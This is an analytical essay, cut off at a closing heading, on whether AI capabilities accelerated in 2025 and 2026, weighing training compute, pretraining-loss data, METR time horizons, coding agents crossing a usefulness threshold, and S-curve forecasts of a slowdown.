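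In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the faster progress that spring. Mythos Preview could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, which would keep producing gains. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible and thought AI's help was still too small to explain progress at three times the usual pace.

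The main evidence that Mythos Preview had a bigger training run was its price, which was about five times that of earlier models and suggests that it was about five times as large. A company that suddenly makes its model much larger gets next year's abilities early, but it can't keep making increases that large.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic was catching up with the rest of the industry. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, though Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. The industry's trend line for that week was just under 160, so a model far ahead of Anthropic's own history was close to the trend for the best models from all companies.

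Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a model from the tier below. Its system card put it only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz concluded that Mythos Preview had beaten the trend because it was larger. If Anthropic had found a method that improves models of every size, and had already used it across its range, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too. The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI's help with research sped up progress, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could have contributed much.

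Later models made the jump look less like an isolated event. On Epoch AI's scale, Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April. Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, less than a point below Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class. These scores are uncertain by about three points either way, and Opus 5 may be larger than earlier Opus models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's November chart of Anthropic's scores, which includes unreleased models, and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. In dprkay's view, Anthropic's own use of Mythos probably caused some of the extra slope.

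In December, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A large training run could explain why Mythos Preview was more capable than expected for its date. But if AI did not contribute to the progress in the months that followed, we need another cause that kept getting stronger to explain it.

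### Dividing up the credit

To build better models, companies need computing power for training and experiments, people to do the research, training data and, increasingly, AI labour. Any of these inputs could explain the faster progress if it began growing faster early enough for researchers to use the increase and train a model before progress sped up.

| Possible cause | Did its growth speed up? | Does the timing fit? |
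|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, from a small base | Well for OpenAI in 2024; for Anthropic, only if scale mattered more than first use |
| Training compute | Not enough to explain Anthropic's speedup, according to METR | It may fit the jump at Mythos Preview |
| Compute for experiments | Anthropic has not published enough to tell | It fits if Anthropic ran more experiments as AI made them easier to set up |
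| AI labour | Yes, especially in 2026 | Too late for 2024, plausible for 2026 |

The list excludes new algorithms because they are a product of research. Even if better algorithms explain a speedup, that doesn't settle whether people or AI systems found them.

In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best models at the time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent gain and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms. Kaplan similarly wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

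These remarks count against the idea that Anthropic simply trained ever larger models, but they don't rule it out for Mythos Preview. In backslashN's Shortform (2026), backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more.

Compute for experiments is a more promising suspect. Researchers use it to test ideas on smaller models before the main training run, and a company can expand it without training anything larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives AI credit for what this compute did. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

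pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. But a company whose researchers have twice as many ideas ready to test has a good reason to give them twice the compute. If it does, progress becomes twice as fast, and in the model labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

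Some of METR's interviews fit this explanation. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see which worked, and another said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and gives no figures that show it. The split also assumes that more compute is always available at the same price. If each doubling made compute about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would buy much less of it, and AI's share would stay at 80%.

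In this story, AI is also the reason Anthropic bought the extra compute, so without AI neither the 44% nor the 36% would have happened. Tadepalli's figure is useful for a government estimating how much it could slow progress by limiting compute. It is less useful for estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which is the comparison that matters for a feedback loop.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

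Two companies have recently published their pretraining loss, which doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning and so helps separate the causes of a speedup. If reinforcement learning caused it, capability scores should rise faster while loss keeps falling at its usual rate. If pretraining improved, loss should fall faster too.

OpenAI published its figures first, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). The figures are for log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss for which lower is better. GPT-3.5 had about 0.99, GPT-4 0.91 and one recent model 0.76. OpenAI measured all three on the same code, which it had kept out of training.

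Kaplan's reply compares models from around the speedup of 2024, with figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects in a table.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models took about a year to gain that much. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with three versions of Claude Sonnet that scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss. This is about as clear as evidence on causes gets in this debate. In 2024, models improved quickly because of what companies did after pretraining.

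In 2026 the pattern at OpenAI reversed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning can't explain this, because OpenAI measures the loss before that stage of training.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks ordinary catching up should be the default explanation for the faster progress, though AI might explain it if it helped researchers improve pretraining. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Once OpenAI had solved the technical problems, it had enough unused computing power to train several larger models in quick succession.

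OpenAI's figures fit a long stall. Loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023 and still about 0.90 for o3 two years later, though GPT-4.5, released shortly before o3, did better. The slow pace before 2026 makes the later pace look more dramatic. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 by November 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year, and the pace since February is about four times that average, not seven. The timing also favours gw at first, because a model released in March needed months of training, so most of the research behind it dates from 2025, when AI was less help.

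However, progress that comes from catching up should eventually slow. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, and Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the current pace, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. If it was only working through a backlog, the same drop should take considerably longer.

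OpenAI's faster pretraining has not yet shown up as a bend in the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR suggested on 5 December. Some models gain more than others from writing out longer reasoning, so a model could be much better at predicting text but have a smaller advantage once every model can reason at length. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

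Anthropic's November model had a much lower loss than its earlier models as well as a higher AECI, so the company's latest gain involved better pretraining too. The two companies' losses aren't directly comparable because each company tests its models on its own code, but the slopes are. Kaplan also warns that companies can shift the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. For example, a company that trains on more code may get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else.

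The loss curves can therefore tell us which stage of training improved. They can't tell us whether people or AI systems improved it.

### What follows if AI is not the cause

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that people who doubt AI's role in the faster progress should still be concerned about a runaway feedback loop, though for a different reason. He divides the loop into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to believe that at least one of these steps is stronger than they thought.

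Suppose Anthropic's research effort grows by 40% a year, and its models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 29. If AI has not made effort grow faster, the same 40% growth now produces almost twice as much progress. When AI eventually takes over more of the research, effort will grow much faster, and each increase will produce more progress than older forecasts assumed. Someone who doubts that AI is speeding up research today should therefore expect it to have a larger effect later.

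The last two years are a good guide to what automated researchers could achieve only if research keeps producing such large gains. Reinforcement learning may have been an unusually productive discovery whose gains companies have now mostly exhausted. In that case, the gains from research were high for a couple of years and will fall back. Companies can also increase research effort by using more compute for experiments, which requires neither AI labour nor larger gains from the same effort.

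Davidson accepts that AI has helped. He thinks that the first step is much stronger than he had believed and the third only a little stronger, and that an accelerating loop "could go either way". On the second step, he reasons that progress doubled because labour grew faster while compute did not, so a shortage of compute can't yet be holding research back much. Tadepalli's argument could weaken this reasoning, because if Anthropic also gave its researchers far more compute for experiments, the doubling does not show what extra labour can do without the extra compute.

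### Data that would settle the cause

The most useful missing figures are for compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and how much of its research AI carries out, but only at one point in time, and detecting a change of pace requires a series. Outsiders could use quarterly figures since early 2024 for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments to check whether compute for any of the three started growing faster before October 2025. If compute for experiments grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's explanation would fail.

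Companies could also publish how much compute they need to reach a fixed level of ability, and repeat the measurement every few months. This would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, though not perfectly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Tests on small models would miss most of that gain, and tests on large models would make it seem due to the algorithm alone, when it also depended on the compute. Companies would therefore have to report results for training runs of several sizes.

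Neither kind of figure shows who found the better algorithms. To show that, a company would need to record where its main advances came from, as Anthropic briefly did for Mythos Preview. For each advance, it could list who had the idea, how many experiments AI set up and ran, and how long the work took compared with similar projects before 2025. Independent evaluators could check the records without publishing the techniques. Anthropic's November model would be the best place to start. If people made the advances behind it with as little help from AI as they had for Mythos Preview, better training methods can explain the progress in 2026 as well as in 2024.

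## The case that steady progress crossed a threshold of usefulness

Many programmers say that AI coding agents became good within a few weeks at the end of 2025. The threshold view is that models were improving at their usual rate and around then became reliable enough for people to hand them whole jobs. If so, programmers would be mistaken to infer from the real change in their work that the technology had begun to improve faster.

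### What developers said

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, said of AI agents that "they just don't work". Three months later he had changed his mind, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but left about 80% to agents in December. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

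The rest of Karpathy's post, much of which *Claude Code #4* reproduces, is more cautious. He wrote that agents made wrong assumptions and acted on them without checking, and he advised anyone who cared about their code to watch the models "like a hawk". Their mistakes had changed from syntax errors to subtle conceptual errors like those of a hasty junior developer. The main effect on him, more than working faster, was that he took on more projects, including some he previously wouldn't have thought worth the effort.

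Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, gave the threshold view its best-known wording. On 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and could now solve much harder coding problems. In April, he said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) that code from earlier models mostly worked but needed very close attention, whereas the new models did what he asked almost all of the time.

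In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, quotes Willison's sentence and gives part of the credit to Claude Code, the software through which Opus 4.5 reads and edits files and runs commands. He also mentions a cause unrelated to the models, which is that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy to experiment a couple of weeks to try them.

Willison has collected similar accounts from others, including the writer Paul Ford and Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents. The sample isn't random, because he files the accounts under a tag named after the November inflection, and programmers who noticed nothing unusual that month had little reason to write about it. The accounts are good evidence that work changed for a number of experienced people, but they don't show how many.

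They are also vague about the date. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, Willison (2025) titled his post *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, which hardly suggests an obvious leap. Six weeks later, he called the release an inflection point. People may need that long to discover what a model can do, but a shared story can also form in that time.

### How small errors add up

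Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step. If an agent gets a single step right with probability p, it completes the job with probability p¹⁰⁰. The table shows how the probability of completing the job changes if the error rate per step halves at regular intervals.

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Length of job with 50% success |
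|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% | about 0% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 0% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | about 0% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 1% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 steps |

The last column doubles from row to row, so it would be a straight line on a chart like METR's. But people with 100-step jobs see agents go from useless to fairly dependable, while those with 10-step jobs see progress slow and those with 1,000-step jobs see little change. Woolf wrote that the new models were an order of magnitude better than those from months before. In the table, halving the error rate from 4% to 2% makes success on the 100-step job several times as likely, so an impression like Woolf's doesn't require a tenfold improvement in the model.

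Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, in general, the longest job an agent completes with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its chance of completing each step correctly. They conclude that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress.

They also tested real models by giving each one a dictionary that paired words with numbers, telling it which words to look up, and asking for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, the accuracy of even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Reasoning models did not have this problem.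 GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

Real thresholds can therefore be sharper than in the table, because a model that avoids its first mistake also avoids the ones that would have followed. A coding agent can also run its program, read the error message and try again, so a single slip no longer ruins the job. Better software around the same model can lower the effective error rate in this way, which supports Fowler's point about Claude Code.

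Task length only partly determines whether an agent succeeds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length simply squared the chance of success, the second figure would be 21%. Agents are better suited to some tasks than others, as METR also found with GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. A person who mostly does one kind of job could see agents go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, while the average over all jobs barely moves.

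Compounding alone is still too slow to explain a change within weeks. If the length of the jobs that agents can do doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2023, the success rate on the 100-step job would take almost nine months to rise from 13% to 61%.

### When delegating starts to pay

People decide whether to use an agent by comparing costs. Suppose a job takes eight hours by hand. Delegating it takes four hours, for writing instructions and checking the result, and if the agent fails, the person has to do the job anyway. The average cost of delegating is then

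4 + 8 × (chance of failure) hours.

If an agent succeeds 37% of the time, delegating takes about nine hours, which is slower than working by hand. At 61%, it takes about seven, which is faster. The break-even success rate is 50%, the time needed to check the work divided by the time needed to do it by hand. A sensible person would go from delegating none of these jobs at 49% to delegating all of them at 51%. Karpathy's switch from delegating 20% of his work to delegating 80% therefore doesn't mean that agents had become four times as good.

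Delegating saves no time at the break-even point. Just above it, at 51% success, someone might have changed their whole way of working yet save only about five minutes per eight-hour job. The large savings come later, as success rises further. This is one reason to distinguish how different work feels from how much faster it has become, since staff don't always judge the speedup well.

Checking also takes less time as agents become more reliable. Willison mostly describes a change in how much attention agents needed from him. If checking takes two hours instead of four, the break-even point falls from 50% to 25%, and some jobs that agents still fail most of the time become worth delegating. A modest improvement in the model can therefore both raise the success rate and lower the break-even point.

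Many people also intervene while an agent is working. At a 1% error rate per step, an agent completes 25 steps about 78% of the time, the same success rate it would have over 100 steps at a 0.25% error rate. Someone who checks every 25 steps can therefore start using agents two halvings of the error rate earlier than someone who wants to leave them alone for all 100. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

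Some kinds of work are much harder to check than others. Willison thinks code is easier for agents than almost anything else because it either works or it doesn't, while a bad essay or lawsuit is much harder to spot. Even within programming, the point at which agents become worth using depends on the project. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said it had written 100% of his code for over two months. But addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, suspects that such a complete change may apply more to new or personal projects than to old systems. A bug in a hobby project affects only its owner, who can therefore check the code less carefully.

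People also don't reassess AI tools every week. Chris Ashworth, who runs a company that makes theatre software, had checked on AI coding occasionally for two years and thought it was garbage. In January 2026 he tried it again and found it astonishing. The Christmas holiday gave many others time to try again in the same fortnight, so they noticed months of progress at the same time.

### The debate about emergent abilities

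AI researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about what happens as models get larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. If abilities do emerge this way, dangerous ones could also appear without warning.

The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers' scoring methods produced most of the suddenness. Suppose an answer has L digits and the model gets each one right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the average score is about p^L, the same formula as for the 100-step job. If the researcher counts wrong digits instead, the average is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as p rises.

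"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It used the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The same answers seemed to show a sudden new ability when only fully correct answers counted, and gradual improvement when partly correct answers earned credit. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

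Later studies found sudden changes even on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models' scores on two broad exams rose sharply only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random choices made in training, and found that their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several measures changed abruptly at the same time.

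Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the famous cases, but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably proposes trusting a claim of emergence more if it survives changes of scoring method, test questions and prompt, and if there is a mechanism to explain it. The stories from November 2025 don't meet this standard, because each user had one way of scoring and their own set of jobs. They may still be right, but they fit smooth improvement just as well as sudden improvement.

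But "mirage" would be a poor description of what the developers experienced. A researcher can give marks for partly correct sums, but 99 correct steps out of 100 won't satisfy a customer who needs a working program. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two engineers who use the same coding agents and measure different but real kinds of progress. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so progress has to level off as success approaches 100%. The other wants agents to complete ever longer tasks, which has no such limit.

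### Testing the view

If a threshold of usefulness explains the accounts of late 2025, continuous measures of capability should show no change in trend in November, and AI should become useful for different kinds of work at different dates.

The time horizon fits the first prediction. On the task set that METR introduced in January 2026, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released three and a half months later, had one of 320 minutes. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about 380 minutes by then. At the 89-day doubling time that METR calculates for the period since 2024, it would have reached about 500. Opus 4.5 was, if anything, slightly behind the trend. The increase could still be enough to cross a threshold. In the 100-step example, lengthening the horizon by the same proportion raises success from 37% to 51%, just past the break-even point.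 However, METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which doesn't rule out a considerable jump.

The capability indexes give this view less support. Epoch AI's public index became steeper in 2024 but not again in late 2025, while Anthropic's own index became steeper from about October 2025. The claim that progress kept its old slope therefore looks wrong for Anthropic. But developers almost certainly noticed something other than the steeper slope that winter, because its effect had had little time to add up. If Anthropic's pace rose from 15 points a year to 29 at the start of October, its models were only about two points ahead of the old trend when Opus 4.5 came out, which is less than two months of progress at the old rate.

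The evidence on when people adopted agents is better. Karpathy had already switched to coding agents by the start of 2026, when the median researcher at OpenAI was still using them only modestly. Before June, all the agents in the research organisation together ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's staff almost certainly had access to good agents, so they probably adopted them later because their work was harder to delegate.

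Agents also became useful for different parts of that work at different times. In January, OpenAI's researchers mainly used agents to write code. By August they used them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, but still used them little for high-level planning. In October, agents succeeded at about 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

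In mathematics, another such date is March 2026, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. METR has found similar exponential trends in agents' time horizons in other domains, but the lengths of those horizons differ greatly. If agents' horizon in a field is a tenth as long as in programming and doubles every 131 days, it reaches the same length about 14 months later.

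OpenAI's figures also suggest that people's use of agents changes faster than the agents' success rate. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. The ratio of agents' working time to people's more than tripled in roughly a third of that period. The comparison is only suggestive, because running several agents at once takes little extra effort, and researchers probably gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

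So many of the stories point to the same few weeks, though thresholds alone should have spread them over a longer period. People who write about programming tools may have similar jobs, which would help explain the clustering. They also got the same models, had the same holiday and read one another's work. But models may have made a real jump in long coding jobs that a broad index averages away. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saw a "step function improvement" since December, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*. A blind test could check this by giving developers old and new models without telling them which is which, and measuring success on the same long jobs. If the summer's models were already slightly below the break-even point, a threshold would be enough to explain the reports.

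### What a threshold can set in motion

Crossing a threshold of usefulness can change what people do as much as faster progress can. Ford, who used to run a software services firm, converted a large and messy dataset for a friend, a job he would once have charged $350,000 for. Ashworth built an application for three people in a few days. He could never have justified building it when it would have taken up his own working time.

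Some of the work that has become practical is research. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had a coding agent look for ways to speed up Liquid, company software that dates from 2005. The agent ran around 120 experiments and made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmark, although hundreds of people had already worked on the code. A set of 974 automatic tests made it easy to check that each change broke nothing. Lütke had adapted the method from Karpathy, who devised it to find better ways of training a small language model.

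Steady progress can therefore cause faster progress later, once models are good enough for researchers to delegate experiments to them. OpenAI reports that its researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments in 2026. It also reports that it had much more computing power, and that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as coding and experiments did. The same sequence would fit METR's judgement that AI contributed less to Anthropic's speedup when it began than a year later. It is consistent to believe both that developers crossed a threshold in November 2025 and that AI was speeding up AI research by the following autumn.

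How long the effect lasts depends on which jobs come next. Once agents complete a kind of job 95% of the time, further improvement on it adds little. Steady progress produces a noticeable turning point only when many jobs are about equally difficult. If jobs were spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, they would come within reach at a steady rate. Programming may be unusual in having so many jobs that take a few hours and that a computer can check. Deciding what to research takes longer and is harder to check, and OpenAI's researchers still mostly do it themselves.

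## The case that the data show no lasting acceleration

The threshold view assumes that AI models are still improving steadily, but some sceptics doubt even that. They argue that the charts cited as evidence of acceleration fit a slowdown about as well, and that they mostly cover tasks that a computer can grade.

### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the statistical argument in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint published in February. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

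They took METR's time horizons for 15 models that were the best of their day, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They then fitted a logistic curve, which has an S shape:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon on date t, K is the ceiling that the horizon approaches, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. The horizon gains more minutes each month until t₀ and fewer each month after it. Ge and colleagues call t₀ the inflection point in the mathematical sense, meaning the date when growth starts to slow, and they put it at 6 June 2025. If they were right, programmers became enthusiastic about coding agents about five months after progress had begun to slow.

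METR had fitted an S-curve in its original 2025 paper and found a turning point far in the future. The two results can differ so much because the early part of an S-curve looks almost like an exponential. Well before t₀, the 1 in the formula's denominator hardly matters, and without it the formula is an exponential. The S-curve falls short of that exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 10% when the curve is at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% at the turning point. In this invented example, the ceiling is 1,000 minutes and the horizon at first doubles every four months.

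| Months from the turning point | Exponential (minutes) | S-curve (minutes) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 16 | 15 | 2% |
| −16 | 63 | 59 | 6% |
| −8 | 250 | 200 | 20% |
| −4 | 500 | 333 | 33% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| +8 | 4,000 | 800 | 80% |

Nobody could detect a 20% shortfall in a single model with intervals as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5. It would be hard to detect even with many precise measurements, because a slightly slower exponential would also fit them closely. An exponential that doubles every 4.3 months stays within about 6% of the S-curve from month −24 to month −8.

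METR declines to fit S-curves for much the same reason. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in them produce very different ceilings, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. Ge and colleagues infer that a slowdown could be close but undetectable. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the same problem affects the date Ge and colleagues give for the turning point, unless the data already extend well past it.

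They thought the data supported their S-curve, which typically missed METR's estimates by about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential missed them by about 18. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, whereas an error of a factor of two on GPT-4's horizon is only a few minutes, so their S-curve depends almost entirely on the last few models. The estimate for the most recent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had an interval from 81 to 411 minutes, so a fit to within 5 minutes is far more precise than the data.

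### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. They split a model's capability into a base part, which comes from pretraining and other ordinary training, and a reasoning part:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can keep overall growth fast while an older one levels off. In the fitted model, the base part reached its turning point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the reasoning part was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. After that, progress would level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

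This is a sensible account of how a long exponential might arise, and it fits the evidence that reasoning models caused the speedup of 2024. Their mathematical proof supports it less than it seems to. It shows that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially, then more slowly, then hardly at all. In that simplified version, the percentage growth rate can only fall, but the rate METR measured rose. Horizons doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, and faster from 2023 onwards. The fitted version can produce a speedup, because its "1 +" lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and then add to growth. But it has more adjustable constants than METR's exponential, and Ge and colleagues could test it only on the data they had used to fit it.

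They present all this as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. They also wrote that later data should be used to judge which forecasts were better, and nearly a year of that data is now available.

### The horizons of 2026

A turning point in June 2025 implies a ceiling of only about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. METR's estimates on its old task set were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in June, and the ceiling is twice its value at the turning point.

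In December 2025, before the preprint appeared, METR published a higher estimate, 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks. Ge and colleagues used data that stop at a model released five days before Opus 4.5. That result alone would not have settled the matter, since its interval began at 110 minutes, but the next two results did. The table gives estimates on the task set that METR introduced in January 2026.

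| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
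| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Even the low ends of the last two intervals are above the ceiling. The change of tasks doesn't explain the gap, because it raised none of the horizons METR re-estimated by more than 55%, and a ceiling 55% higher would still be only 5.2 hours. The June 2025 date is therefore wrong.

The two-part version held up somewhat longer, because its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every seven months, that exponential reaches a time horizon of a little under five hours in April and a little over six in July. Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours in April, so both the sceptical forecast and the exponential it was meant to replace were much too low.

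People who expected fast progress made the same mistake. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could do most of them.

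METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the record. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. This also looks too high for the two-part version. In that version, both parts had passed their turning points by July 2026, so each could grow by less than a factor of two from then on. The horizon therefore had to stay below about 25 hours, four times its July level, whereas a working week is 40 hours. This comparison is looser than the earlier one because the tasks have changed again.

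Another forecast of a slowdown could still prove right. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a blog post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' computing power. By November this had not happened on METR's tasks. In the comments, readers noted that Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was close to the straight line through earlier models, so measurement noise might have inflated its jump at 50%. That was a good reason to distrust the February result, but noise in one measurement can't explain the week-long tasks in November.

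### What survives of the statistical argument

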